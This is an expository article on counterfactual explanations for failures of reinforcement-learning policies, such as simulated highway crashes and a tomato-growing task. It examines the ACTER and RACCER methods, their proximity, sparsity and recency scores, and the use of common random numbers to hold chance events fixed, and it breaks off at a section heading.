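# Counterfactual explanations for failures of reinforcement-learning policies

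## Policies, failures and counterfactual explanations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. Today the policy is usually a neural network with far too many parameters for anyone to read. Even a well-trained policy sometimes fails. For example, a policy that drives a simulated car safely on most trips will sometimes hit another vehicle, and the developer wants to know what the car could have done differently just before the crash. A counterfactual explanation of the crash is a second run that starts from the same point shortly before the collision, differs in a few actions and ends without a collision.

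### States, actions and chance

The highway simulator used for the experiments in *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) illustrates the basic terms. At each step the agent, the program that makes the decisions, receives a state, which consists of the coordinates and speeds of the vehicles around it. It then picks one of five actions: move one lane left, move one lane right, accelerate, brake, or carry on as before. The simulator then moves all the vehicles, produces the next state and gives the agent a reward, a number that depends on avoiding collisions, keeping a good speed and staying in the rightmost lane. A run is the sequence of states and actions from one drive, and a failing run is one that ends in the failure to be explained, here a collision. The paper's algorithm, also called ACTER, searches for counterfactual runs.

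The usual mathematical model of all this is the Markov decision process. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$: the possible states, the possible actions, a transition function that governs how an action changes the state, the rewards, and a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so that the earlier history matters only through the state it has produced. The agent's performance from step $t$ onwards is its return,

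$$G_t = \sum_{i=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t-1} r_i .$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a crash penalty that arrives as the third reward from now counts at 81% of its size. A policy $\pi$ maps each state to an action, or to a set of probabilities over actions, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Because expected return is an average, this objective does not rule out a crash on a particular stretch of road, provided the policy does well enough elsewhere.

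An environment is stochastic when the same action in the same state can lead to different next states. The general definition of the transition function in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) therefore gives a probability for each possible next state. On the simulated highway, the randomness comes from the other drivers, who move independently of the agent. In the second ACTER task, growing a tomato plant, it comes from the weather. The policy can also be random. *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, 2025) gives the example of a poker-playing agent that picks some actions at random so that opponents cannot predict it. Randomness makes it harder to say what the car could have done to avoid a crash, because a manoeuvre that would have prevented the crash may have depended on a neighbouring driver happening to brake.

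### The loan applicant and the closest possible world

Counterfactual explanations came into machine learning through a debate, set off by European data-protection law, about whether people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Nobody knew how to explain a model with millions of interacting variables to a layperson. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explaining decisions without describing the model's internal workings. In their example, a bank's system refuses a loan to an applicant with an annual income of £30,000, and the explanation is that it would have offered the loan at an income of £45,000.

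A counterfactual explanation has the general form: the model gave score $p$ because certain variables had certain values; if those variables had taken other values and everything else had stayed the same, it would have given score $p'$. Many such statements are true of any one loan refusal. An income of a million pounds would also have secured the loan, but knowing this is of little use to the applicant. Wachter and colleagues therefore prefer the statement that changes the values as little as possible. They call the situation it describes the closest possible world, a notion with roots in the philosophy of counterfactuals, including David Lewis's 1973 work. They doubt that the single closest world is always the most useful, and suggest that describing several nearby worlds may help a person more, because some facts about a life are easier to change than others and there is no agreed measure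 of distance.

A counterfactual explanation describes how a decision depends on facts outside the model. It does not require an account of the model's inner workings or knowledge of cause and effect in the world.

This works because a loan model makes one prediction and did not influence the applicant's income of £30,000. A driving policy's earlier actions, however, largely determine the car's lane and speed at the moment of the crash. The condition "with everything else unchanged" is harmless in the loan case, but in the driving case it means putting the car in another lane without changing the other vehicles' positions or anything that happened earlier.

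### Which question the explanation answers

Early counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning kept the format of the loan example almost unchanged. Given a state in which the policy chose action $a$, the explanation is a similar state in which it would have chosen $a'$. Researchers mostly generated these altered states with neural networks. Such an explanation concerns the policy's decision at one instant and does not explain how the agent could have reached the altered state.

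Other methods look for the altered state along paths that the agent could take. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) describe two versions of the RACCER algorithm that differ in where the path begins. RACCER-Advance starts from the present state and searches for future actions that would bring the agent to a state where it decides differently. RACCER-Rewind goes back some steps and searches for different past actions that would have led to such a state.

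Gajcin turns this into a formal distinction. Let $x_n$ be the state in question and $x_{n-k}$ the state $k$ actions earlier. A forward counterfactual is a state reachable from $x_n$, and a backward counterfactual is one reachable from $x_{n-k}$. Psychologists call the forward kind a prefactual, as in "if you earn more in future, your next application will succeed". "Had you earned more, this one would have succeeded" is a counterfactual in the narrow sense. In supervised learning the two are more or less interchangeable, but psychological experiments suggest that people process them differently.

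No action taken after a crash can undo it, so the search for a counterfactual has to start earlier. ACTER goes back over a window of $k$ actions before the failure and looks for a counterfactual sequence, which is an alternative list of actions that starts at the beginning of the window and avoids the failure. A yes-or-no function of the state determines what counts as failure. ACTER succeeds when the failure does not happen, whereas RACCER-Rewind succeeds when the policy ends up making a different decision.

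The question of which earlier actions would have prevented a bad outcome was easy to overlook. The earlier review by Gajcin and Dusparic tabulates fifteen kinds of counterfactual explanation for reinforcement learning, and none of them addresses it. The table crosses five things that might have been different (state features, the agent's goal, its objective, outside events, social expectations) with three things the agent might then have chosen (an action, a plan, a policy). *ACTER* took up the question two years later. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction between its own aim, finding actions with better outcomes, and the older aim of explaining a choice.

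Gajcin acknowledges a limitation of explanations that focus on outcomes. The alternative actions are ones the policy did not take, so we learn little from them about why it acted as it did. Suppose the explanation is that a lower speed would have prevented the crash. The policy may have misjudged the distance to the next car, or it may have treated that car as moving fast enough to make room. The explanation is equally consistent with both. Gajcin concludes that a list of changed actions can correct a policy without explaining it, and leaves such corrections out of the thesis. This seems right, but it is hard to square with the subtitle of *ACTER*, which presents the method as a way to explain policies. A counterfactual sequence explains the failure by showing which recent actions it depended on and whether it could have been avoided. Finding out what the network had learned about distances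 requires another tool.

### Two safe lanes, one of them out of reach

Gajcin and Dusparic argue for searching over actions with an example at the start of *ACTER*. A car collides with another vehicle. It would have been safe in either of two alternative states, one lane to the left or one lane to the right. Judged by state features, the two are equally good explanations, since each moves the car over by one lane. But another vehicle was in the left lane in the moments before the crash, so the car could have moved safely only to the right.

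A method that uses only the moment of the crash cannot tell these two states apart. The difference lies in the preceding steps, in where the other vehicle was when the car would have had to start its manoeuvre. If a method goes back to the start of the window and simulates both manoeuvres, "change lane to the left" ends in a collision with the obstacle, while "change lane to the right" avoids it. A driver or developer can use this result because it specifies which action to take and when. Gajcin and Dusparic call such an explanation actionable.

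The lane example is one case of a general mismatch between how alike two states look and how far apart they lie in the course of a run. Gajcin offers several others:

- A farmer asks why a system predicts a poor tomato harvest, and hears that beans would have yielded more. The two situations differ in a single feature, the crop. Yet the choice of crop came at the very start of the season, and everything since would have gone differently. "More water yesterday" is the nearer alternative.
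- A chess position without kings may resemble an ordinary position closely, and no sequence of legal moves leads to it.
- A refused loan applicant could obtain the missing money by playing the lottery. That is one action away, but an applicant would probably have to repeat it many times before it worked.

Counting actions is not enough either. As in the lottery case, a short path that depends on luck can take longer in practice than a reliable path with more actions.

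Because the method carries out real actions in the environment, every state it finds for the car is reachable and the rules of the environment hold along the whole path, so nobody has to write those rules down as constraints on the explanation. However, the method needs an environment that it can restart from the middle of a run, and fewer environments allow this than one might expect. When Gajcin and colleagues applied their explanation library to a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme, they had to add a function that resets the simulator to an arbitrary intermediate state. No such function exists for a policy already at work in the physical world, so the search has to rely on a model of that world or on recorded data.

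### Marking the moment of failure

Most earlier tools for examining a run stop at pointing to the parts that matter. HIGHLIGHTS, one of the best known, relies on the action-value function $Q(s,a)$, the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. It selects the states with the largest gap between the best and the worst action,

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

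The gap is small on an empty road, where nearly anything the car does turns out fine, and large beside a lorry. A related set of measures, called interestingness elements, picks out states that the agent visits unusually often or rarely, states where it is especially sure or unsure of its action, and local peaks and troughs in its estimate of how well it is doing. EDGE trains a separate, readable model to predict how a run will end and reports which time steps contributed most to the prediction. For a lost game of the video game Pong, it produces a strip of frames shaded by importance.

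A developer who learns that the fourth step before the crash was critical knows where to look, but not whether braking, changing lanes or any other action there would have helped. A state can also seem important without having caused the crash. It may show a wide gap in $Q$ because one of its actions is disastrous, even though the agent never took that action and the crash had another cause. The $Q$ values are also the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong in the same situations where it fails.

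*Know your Trajectory* (2025) combines the two approaches by ranking whole runs by importance, then testing what happens when the agent departs from the top-ranked run. On Acrobot, a benchmark in which a jointed arm has to swing itself upwards, every departure took longer than the original. On LunarLander, a simulated moon landing, departures consistently earned less reward. This is decent evidence that the original runs were good, though it comes from one selected run per task. To explain a failing run, the method would have to find a departure that turns out better, which requires searching for one instead of merely sampling a few.

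### A small literature

Few researchers have attempted that search. Saulières reviewed papers published up to 2024 and counted 238 that fall directly within explainable reinforcement learning. Only 13 of them explain a particular sequence of interactions, the smallest of the survey's three groups (the others explain whole policies or single actions). The 13 divide as follows:

| What the paper does with a sequence | Papers |
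|---|---|
| Builds a counterfactual sequence to compare with it | 6 |
| Marks its most important elements | 4 |
| Makes the underlying decision process readable | 3 |

Six papers, about 2.5% of the field, build counterfactual sequences, and fewer still address how a failure could have been avoided. Two of the six take the alternative from a user's question, such as "why not go this way?", and play it out. Another compares runs by the kinds of risk they involve. That leaves *ACTER*, which uses an evolutionary algorithm, and two papers that use dynamic programming, which solves a long decision problem by working through its smaller parts.

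Gajcin and Dusparic describe ACTER as, to their knowledge, the first approach that can offer a sequence of actions preventing an unwanted outcome. However, their related-work discussion cites two earlier algorithms, based on causal inference, that find counterfactual action sequences. The differences they list are real but narrower than that claim suggests. The earlier algorithms handle only discrete actions, define failure only as low reward, and do not return a varied set of alternatives.

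Research has grown somewhat since the survey's cut-off. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) sorts the work on Markov decision processes into two lines, one that makes minimal changes to a whole strategy and one that looks for paths departing from an observed path in at most a fixed number of actions. In October 2026, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) showed how to compute the fewest action changes that lift an observed path above a chosen level of reward, even under the worst model of the environment its method allows. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026), from the same month, starts from failing runs and looks for a minimal set of elements whose change alters the result. In August 2026, Gajcin and colleagues still described counterfactual methods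 in reinforcement learning as limited, which they attributed partly to a lack of openly available tools for producing and evaluating them.

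## Defining the failure and measuring closeness to the failing run

Gajcin and Dusparic define failure in ACTER with a function $F$, which is 1 for a state in which the failure has happened and 0 for any other state. Suppose the car crashes in state $x_n$, so that $F(x_n) = 1$. The window starts at state $x_{n-k}$, and the policy's actions from there up to the crash are $A = [a_{n-k}, \ldots, a_{n-1}]$. ACTER replaces them with a counterfactual sequence of the same length, $A^* = [a^*_{n-k}, \ldots, a^*_{n-1}]$, and leaves everything before the window unchanged. Inside the window, the car follows the new sequence exactly, even if a neighbouring driver does something to which the policy would normally react.

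The simulator has to return to $x_{n-k}$ for every candidate, which requires saving more than the state the policy receives. The saved copy must also include vehicles further away, what the other drivers are about to do, and the simulator's position in its stream of random numbers. If any of this is missing, the original actions may no longer end in the crash. The developer can check the copy by restoring it, replaying the original actions and confirming that the car still crashes. If the simulator has no save function, the developer can often repeat the whole drive with the same random seed (the number that fixes all of the simulator's random draws) and change the actions only once the window begins. This gives the same starting state but takes longer, because every candidate requires a full drive.

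### What counts as a failure

ACTER lets whoever wants the explanation define $F$. In their experiments, Gajcin and Dusparic used the clear cases of a collision on the highway and the death of the tomato plant, which can result from overwatering, underwatering or not harvesting the ripe plant. The same search would work if failure meant leaving the rightmost lane, driving too slowly or following another vehicle too closely. Users may also define failure differently from developers. In Gajcin's example, a safety-minded user wants an explanation every time the car exceeds a speed limit that the user has set.

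A function of a single state cannot capture some failures. An energy-conscious owner considers wasted fuel a failure, for example, but the waste builds up over a whole drive. The developer can handle this by adding the fuel used so far to the state. A yes-or-no test also treats a near miss as a complete success, so a car that passes a lorry with a centimetre to spare gets $F = 0$, the same as a car that never came near it. A developer who cares about the margin has to build it into $F$, for instance by counting any gap of less than two metres as a failure.

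Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that software could also find failures automatically by picking out states where the reward reaches a local minimum, but they leave this for future work. This method can miss failures when the reward function is badly designed, because a policy can then collect high rewards while doing something nobody wanted.

*Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* accepts any alternative that starts in the same state as the observed run and earns a higher total reward, without using a failure function. In the paper's example, an agent sets insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes. It earns rewards for keeping blood glucose in a target range and penalties for levels below 70 or above 180 mg/dL. The observed hour of treatment earned 12.8, and the best of three alternatives earned 13.7.

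This suits outcomes that come in degrees and requires no threshold. But an alternative that earned 12.9 would also qualify even if the patient's glucose still fell below 70, because better values during the rest of the hour can outweigh the penalty. Someone who wants to know how to avoid a dangerous low needs a failure function, perhaps with the reward reported alongside.

### How far back to look

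Gajcin and Dusparic use a window of $k = 5$ actions on the highway and $k = 10$ on the farm. They give no rule for choosing $k$ and say only that it depends on the task, since a few steps may be enough for a car crash, while a medical failure may require looking back months or years.

If the window is too short, the crash may already be unavoidable when it opens. The search then finds no alternative, just as it would if it had missed one. ACTER found no alternative for 11% of its 247 highway crashes, and we can't tell from the published figures whether none existed or the search missed them. With five possible actions and five steps, there are $5^5 = 3{,}125$ lists of actions, including the failing run itself. Simulating the other 3,124 for each unexplained crash would have shown whether an alternative existed, at least for the chance events of that run. With ten steps there are almost ten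 million lists, too many to check exhaustively in practice.

A developer can also start with $k = 1$, try every replacement for the last action, and lengthen the window one step at a time until an alternative avoids the crash. The window length at that point shows the last moment at which the crash was still avoidable. But a search that stops there finds only last-second rescues, and a longer window might have turned up a calmer manoeuvre.

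Very long windows cause a different problem. If the car brakes fifty steps before the crash, it may be among entirely different vehicles by the time the crash would have happened. The car avoids the crash, but the new run has little in common with the original and explains little about it.

### A crash postponed by one step

An alternative counts as valid if it avoids the failure when the chance events of the failing run are held fixed. Gajcin and Dusparic write this condition as

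$$F\big(A^*(x_{n-k})|_{P_T}\big) = 0,$$

where $P_T$ stands for the chance events and the expression in the large brackets is the state that the car reaches by following $A^*$. Taken literally, the formula tests one state, the one at the end of the window.

Suppose that one step before the crash the car is 6 metres behind a lorry and closing in by 8 metres per step. Braking on the last step reduces this to 5 metres per step. The car is then 1 metre behind the lorry when the window ends, so $F = 0$ and the alternative is valid. On the next step the policy brakes again and the car closes in by only 2 metres, but it has just 1 metre left and hits the lorry. The crash has only been delayed by one step, but the explanation given to the developer is that braking on the last step would have prevented it.

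A test of the final state can also miss failures that begin and end within the window. If the failure is exceeding a speed limit, a car that speeds on the third step and slows down by the fifth passes the test. Crashes are less of a problem because simulators normally end the run at the collision.

The remedy is to let the simulation run on for another $m$ steps and test every state along the way:

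$$F(s_t) = 0 \quad \text{for every } t = n-k+1, \ldots, n+m.$$

The original policy is the natural choice to drive the car during the $m$ extra steps. The explanation then means that, had the car taken these actions, the policy could have carried on safely from there. The value of $m$ should be large enough for the car to get clear of the lorry, but if it runs to hundreds of steps, the policy may crash into something else, and it would be unfair to reject the alternative for that. The recorded chance events stop at step $n$, where the failing run ended, so the simulator then has to continue the same random stream or draw new events.

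If the experiments followed the printed formula exactly, the 89% of crashes for which ACTER found an alternative include any that the alternative only postponed. Methods that compare total reward over a fixed period have the same problem. For example, insulin keeps lowering blood glucose long after the injection, so a larger dose near the end of the observed hour may look harmless during that hour but cause dangerously low blood glucose later.

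### Proximity, sparsity and recency

Many lists of actions may avoid a given crash, so ACTER uses three scores to measure how closely each list resembles the failing run. Lower scores mean closer resemblance. In the formulas below, $[a_{n-i} \neq a^*_{n-i}]$ equals 1 if the action $i$ steps before the failure has changed and 0 otherwise.

Proximity is the average difference between the original and the alternative actions. For discrete actions, such as the five on the highway, and for continuous ones, such as an amount of water, it is respectively

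$$P = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} [a_{n-i} \neq a^*_{n-i}] \qquad \text{and} \qquad P = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} |a_{n-i} - a^*_{n-i}| .$$

Sparsity is the number of changed actions, on the grounds that people prefer explanations that pick out a few important elements:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{k} [a_{n-i} \neq a^*_{n-i}] .$$

Recency gives each changed action a weight equal to its distance from the failure, so that early changes cost more:

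$$R = \frac{2}{k(k+1)} \sum_{i=1}^{k} i\,[a_{n-i} \neq a^*_{n-i}] .$$

The formula for recency printed in the paper lacks the weight $i$, which must be a mistake. Without the weight, every change would count equally regardless of its position, and recency would just be the discrete proximity multiplied by $2/(k+1)$. The published results confirm the mistake. Gajcin and Dusparic ran five simpler comparison methods that change exactly one of the five highway actions. Without the weight, each method would score $2/30$, or about 0.07, but the reported averages range from 0.09 to 0.31. The coefficient in front of the sum also makes sense only with the weight, because if all $k$ actions change, the weighted sum is $k(k+1)/2$ and the score is exactly 1.

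In an invented example that illustrates the scores, the policy chose faster, faster, idle, faster, idle over a window of five steps and then crashed. The six alternatives below differ from this run only in where the car brakes. The last column gives the temporal distance, which is the number of actions from the first changed one to the end of the window. Gajcin uses this simpler measure for the RACCER algorithms.

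| Alternative | Brakes at step | Sparsity | Proximity | Recency | Temporal distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 1/15 ≈ 0.07 | 1 |
| c2 | 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 2/15 ≈ 0.13 | 2 |
| c3 | 4 and 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 3/15 = 0.20 | 2 |
| c4 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 5/15 ≈ 0.33 | 5 |
| c5 | 1, 4 and 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 8/15 ≈ 0.53 | 5 |
| c6 | 3, 4 and 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 6/15 = 0.40 | 3 |

For c3, the change at step 5 is one action before the crash and the change at step 4 is two actions before it, so the sum is $1 + 2 = 3$ and recency is $3 \times 2/30 = 3/15$. The scores compare lists of actions and do not measure whether braking at those moments would have prevented the crash.

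In every row, proximity is sparsity divided by five. This holds for any discrete task because both formulas count mismatches. In the highway results, which report sparsity as a share of the window, the two are equal for every method, at 0.20 for the five simpler methods and 0.30 for ACTER. ACTER still treats them as separate objectives. The duplication cannot change which candidates dominate others, but it makes NSGA-II count closeness twice when measuring how crowded the candidates are.

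In the recency column, c6 scores worse than c4, even though c6 changes actions only in the last three steps and c4 changes the very first action. Recency adds up the weights of all changed actions, so three late changes can outweigh one early change. The score therefore mixes how early the changes come with how many there are, and sparsity already measures how many. Temporal distance depends only on when the first change comes, so it ranks c6 ahead of c4. It does not distinguish c4 from c5, which both begin at step 1, but sparsity does, so the two measures together separate all six alternatives. If the chance events are held fixed, the new run is identical to the old one up to the first changed action, so temporal distance is the largest number of states in the window that can differ.

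Counting changed actions ignores whether the changes are consecutive. Both c5 and c6 have a sparsity of 3, but a driver would probably describe c6 as one manoeuvre, "brake from step 3 onwards", and c5 as two. Counting unbroken stretches of changed actions would give 1 for c6 and 2 for c5, which seems closer to how much a person has to remember.

### Why late changes count as closer

Gajcin and Dusparic take the idea of recency from psychology. Byrne (2019), in *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that some counterfactuals help people understand a system more than others, and that the ones people create themselves are a guide to which ones help. When people imagine how an outcome could have been different, they tend to change the most recent event. Suppose two people each toss a coin and win a prize only if the coins match. The first tosses heads and the second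 tails. A different result on either toss would have won the prize, but people more readily imagine the second toss coming out differently. Similarly, it is more useful to tell a driver that going slightly slower a few moments earlier would have prevented the crash than to say that the car should never have entered the street.

But the two coin tosses are independent. When each event in a story causes the next, people tend to undo the first one. In *Counterfactual Reasoning Deficits in Schizophrenia Patients*, 24 of 40 healthy participants undid the first of four events in such a story and 8 undid the last. The pattern was much weaker in *Counterfactual Reasoning in Non-psychotic First-Degree Relatives of People with Schizophrenia*, where 13 of 44 healthy participants chose the first event and 9 the last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The preference for the first event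 may therefore be modest, but neither study found a preference for the last.

The steps before a crash look more like a causal chain than coin tosses. Accelerating at step 1 brings the car closer to the lorry at step 2, which limits what braking can do at step 4. The psychological case for recency is therefore weaker in reinforcement learning than the citation suggests. Late changes are still preferable for practical reasons, because they leave more of the original run intact and fewer chance events come between the change and the crash.

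The highway results contain a hint of what a preference for late changes may cost. Since the five simpler methods change one action each, multiplying their average recency by 15 gives the average number of steps between the changed action and the crash:

| The method changes the action where | Average steps before the crash | Share of crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|
| the agent is most certain | 1.4 | 15% |
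| the run is at a local low point | 1.8 | 20% |
| the choice of action matters most (HIGHLIGHTS) | 2.7 | 23% |
| the agent is least certain | 3.8 | 53% |
| the run is at a local high point | 4.7 | 44% |

The two methods whose successful changes came earliest avoided at least about twice as many crashes as the other three. This is suggestive at most, because the averages cover only the changes that worked and the methods also differ in why they pick a particular action. But it fits ordinary driving experience, where braking early works more often than braking late.

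Recency misleads most when the decisive mistake came early. In the invented run, the policy accelerated twice at the start, and the real error may have been approaching the lorry at that speed. If c1 and c4 both avoid the crash, they tie on sparsity and proximity, and recency favours c1, the emergency stop. A developer who acts on c1 teaches the policy to brake harder at the last moment, but it would probably be better to act on c4 and teach it to keep its distance. On the farm, a plant that dies of overwatering has usually had too much water for days, so the last day's watering explains little.

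ACTER reduces the problem by treating recency as one of several objectives. An early change such as c4 can stay in the results if it beats the late ones on another objective, such as certainty, which is the probability that the change would work again if chance events went differently. Otherwise, ACTER drops it, even if a developer might have learned from it.

### Actions that differ in size or meaning

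The discrete formula treats all mismatches as equal. At step 4 of the invented run, the policy accelerated. Replacing this action with either idling or braking counts as 0.2, although idling is the milder change. Gajcin and Dusparic intend to improve on this with encoders, neural networks that turn each action into a list of numbers so that similar actions end up close together.

For a few actions, a hand-made scale may be enough. If accelerating is 1, idling 0 and braking −1, then c1, which replaces idling with braking, differs from the failing run by 1, while c2 and c4, which replace accelerating with braking, each differ by 2. The scale also breaks the tie between c5 and c6, which differ from the failing run by 5 and 4. Proximity now measures something that sparsity does not. But lane changes do not fit on this scale, and somebody would have to decide whether moving left is a bigger change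 than braking. One could instead simulate both actions from the same state and compare where the car ends up. This would also identify changes that have no effect, such as an instruction to move left in the leftmost lane.

With continuous actions the main difficulty is the unit of measurement. Suppose a policy controls steering, which varies over a range of 0.2 radians, and acceleration, which varies over 10 metres per second squared. In raw numbers, a steering change of 0.1 is ten times smaller than an acceleration change of 1. Relative to what the car normally does, it is five times larger, since it covers half the steering range and the other covers a tenth of the acceleration range. Gajcin describes two corrections that researchers use for the input features of ordinary prediction models and that would carry over to actions:

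- The Gower distance divides each difference by the observed range. Where the values are categories, a mismatch counts as 1.
- The distance that Wachter and colleagues proposed divides by the median absolute deviation, a measure of how far values typically lie from their median. It is less sensitive to a few extreme values, but it breaks down if the car steers straight ahead more than half the time, because the deviation is then zero.

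The farm task needs something like the Gower distance because its agent either applies between 1 and 10 litres of water or harvests the plant, and subtraction gives no distance between three litres and a harvest. The reported scores fit such a scheme. The simpler methods that found alternatives changed one action in ten, and all have a proximity of exactly 0.10, as if that one change counted as a full mismatch. ACTER changed about four actions in ten (sparsity 0.42) but has a proximity of only 0.14, so most of its changes must have been small adjustments to the watering. Sparsity and proximity therefore measure different things in this task.

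*Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* takes another route and measures each change relative to the size of the original action:

$$D = \sum_{i=0}^{n} \frac{|a_{t+i} - a'_{t+i}|}{|a_{t+i}| + \delta} ,$$

where $t$ is the first step of the run, $a'$ the alternative action and $\delta$ a small positive number that prevents division by zero. Raising an insulin dose from 0.03 to 0.06 units costs about 1, while raising one from 3 to 3.03 units costs about 0.01. For medicines this is reasonable, since doubling a dose matters more than adding a trace to a large one. The measure is lopsided, however: going from one unit to two costs twice as much as going from two to one. It also behaves badly where the original action was zero. With $\delta = 0.01$, a first dose of 0.03 units costs 3. If the same measure were applied to a car driving straight ahead, even a slight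 turn of the wheel would look like an enormous change, although steering might be the best way to avoid the crash.

Distance from the failing run does not determine whether a change is acceptable, because a small increase in insulin may go against a doctor's instructions while a large reduction may be safe. The paper therefore uses a separate rule to fix the action in certain states, for example at 0.03 units whenever blood glucose is below 100 mg/dL. The search can change only the actions in other states. In highway driving, a developer could use the same kind of rule to exclude lane changes into gaps that are too small, however close they are to the failing run.

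## Estimating whether an alternative would avoid failure again

An alternative can be very close to the failing run and still end in the same failure. Gajcin and Dusparic therefore test each alternative in two ways, which they illustrate with the tomato plant. The plant has died in a run with sunny weather, and ACTER tries giving it more water at the start of the window. To test validity, ACTER simulates this alternative in the same sunny weather and checks whether the plant survives. To estimate certainty, it also simulates the alternative in other weather and calculates how often the plant survives. Extra water may save the plant in sunshine but drown it in rain, in which case the alternative is valid but has low certainty.

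Gajcin and Dusparic want both tests because the exact circumstances of a failure rarely recur, and users who follow advice that worked only by luck may lose trust in the system. In Gajcin's medical example, a patient got worse under one treatment, and another treatment would have led to a moderate recovery in 99% of cases and a full recovery in 1%. An explanation that shows the patient fully recovered describes a possible outcome but misrepresents the treatment's usual effect.

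An alternative can also fail the validity test despite a high certainty. It may avoid failure in 95% of fresh runs but not in the original run, because that run contained a rare event that makes the alternative fail. ACTER discards such alternatives because it treats validity as a strict requirement. That makes sense for explaining one particular crash, but a developer who wants to improve the policy might want to see them.

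Certainty should also be compared with a baseline, which the ACTER results do not include. The policy's own actions failed under the chance events of one run, but they might have been safe under others. If the original five actions avoid the crash in 70% of new runs, an alternative with a certainty of 0.70 is no safer in general. Simulating the original actions takes no more computation than testing one extra candidate.

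### Counting safe runs

The estimate takes four steps:

1. Restore the simulator to the state at the start of the window, $x_{n-k}$.
2. Supply new random numbers for all chance events from then on.
3. Carry out the alternative $A^*$ and record whether the failure happens.
4. Do this $N$ times and divide the number of runs without failure by $N$.

If $W_1, \ldots, W_N$ are the stochastic configurations of the $N$ runs, the estimate is

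$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \big[F\big(A^*(x_{n-k})|_{W_j}\big) = 0\big].$$

The configurations used for the estimate should not include the failing run's own. A valid alternative avoids failure in that configuration by definition, so including it as one of $N = 10$ would raise an average estimate from 0.75 to 0.775.

The definition printed in *ACTER* instead gives the probability that $F = 0$ "for all $W$", which, taken literally, means that the alternative is safe in every possible configuration. The result would then be yes or no, and one configuration that leads to failure would make it no. But the paper's text and plant illustration describe a proportion, and Gajcin's later definition for the RACCER algorithms drops the "for all". *ACTER* also confusingly calls the measure "stochastic uncertainty", although higher values are better. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*,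 define a similar measure as one minus the probability of success, but their formula for computing it counts successes without subtracting anything. They use ten simulations per candidate, while *ACTER* does not give a number.

Every simulation starts with the same vehicles at the same distances, so certainty covers only some of the similar situations in which Gajcin and Dusparic want explanations to be useful. A developer could cover more of them by also shifting the starting positions and speeds slightly from run to run.

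### The same seed can bring different luck

Certainty can be estimated with new random numbers, but validity requires the ones from the failing run, and keeping chance fixed is hard. Gajcin and Dusparic count the behaviour of all the other cars as part of the stochastic configuration. If the simulator replayed this behaviour exactly, every other car would follow its recorded path. If the agent braked, the car behind would run into it, because that car had no reason to slow down in the failing run.

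What has to stay the same is the randomness behind the drivers' behaviour, and the drivers must remain free to react. A structural causal model expresses this with an equation for each next state,

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, u_t),$$

where $u_t$ is a hidden noise value. Replaying the run under another action means changing $a_t$ and keeping $u_t$. In a simulator, the noise consists of the random numbers that the program draws. Without a simulator, researchers have to infer it from data.

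Restarting the simulator with the same random seed may not give the alternative the same chance events, because many simulators take all their random numbers from a single sequence, in whatever order they need them. Suppose the next two numbers at step 4 of the failing run are 0.62 and 0.15. A driver close behind the agent uses 0.62 to decide whether to overtake, and does not overtake. The lorry ahead brakes if its number is below 0.3. It gets 0.15, so it brakes and the agent hits it.

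Suppose an alternative makes the agent accelerate at step 3 instead of idling. By step 4, the driver behind is too far away to consider overtaking, so that driver doesn't need a number. The lorry therefore gets 0.62 and does not brake. The simulator reports no crash, and the developer receives the explanation that the car should have accelerated towards the lorry.

*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes the same fault in simulated epidemics. Its example program draws one random number to decide whether person 1 catches a disease, another to set the incubation period if they do, and then one to decide whether person 2 catches it. If a vaccine protects person 1, the program skips the incubation draw and uses that number for person 2, who may then fall ill because person 1 was vaccinated. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using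 common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) notes that such noise can make a purely beneficial measure appear to increase disease.

The fault affects validity but not certainty. As Buffalo and colleagues stress, averages over many independent seeds remain correct.

The traditional remedy is to give each random process its own sequence, for example one for overtaking and one for braking. The lorry would then get the same braking number in both runs. But if one driver no longer has to decide whether to brake, the braking numbers still shift for every driver after that one. Klein and colleagues solved this in their disease simulator, Starsim, by giving each type of decision its own sequence, moving the sequence to a set position at every time step, and assigning each simulated person a permanent place in it. At step 4 on the highway, the driver in place 7 would always get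 the seventh braking number, whether or not the first six drivers needed theirs.

Buffalo and colleagues go further and compute each random number directly from the seed and a label for the event, such as "driver 7, braking, step 4". This requires deciding what counts as the same event. If the alternative puts the agent behind a different vehicle and the label names the driver, the new vehicle gets its own random number, but if the label is "the vehicle ahead brakes at step 4", it gets the lorry's unlucky one. Buffalo and colleagues discuss the same choice for a patient seen by a different healthcare worker, and conclude that it is a modelling assumption that software cannot make on its own. For crashes, naming the driver seems more natural, since inattention belongs to a particular driver.

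Buffalo and colleagues also describe a simple check, using a placebo vaccine as an example. The developer adds a process to the simulator that draws random numbers but affects nothing, then replays the original actions. If the crash no longer happens in the same way, the random numbers are going to the wrong events. An unchanged crash suggests that they are going to the right events but doesn't prove it.

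### Ten runs or a hundred

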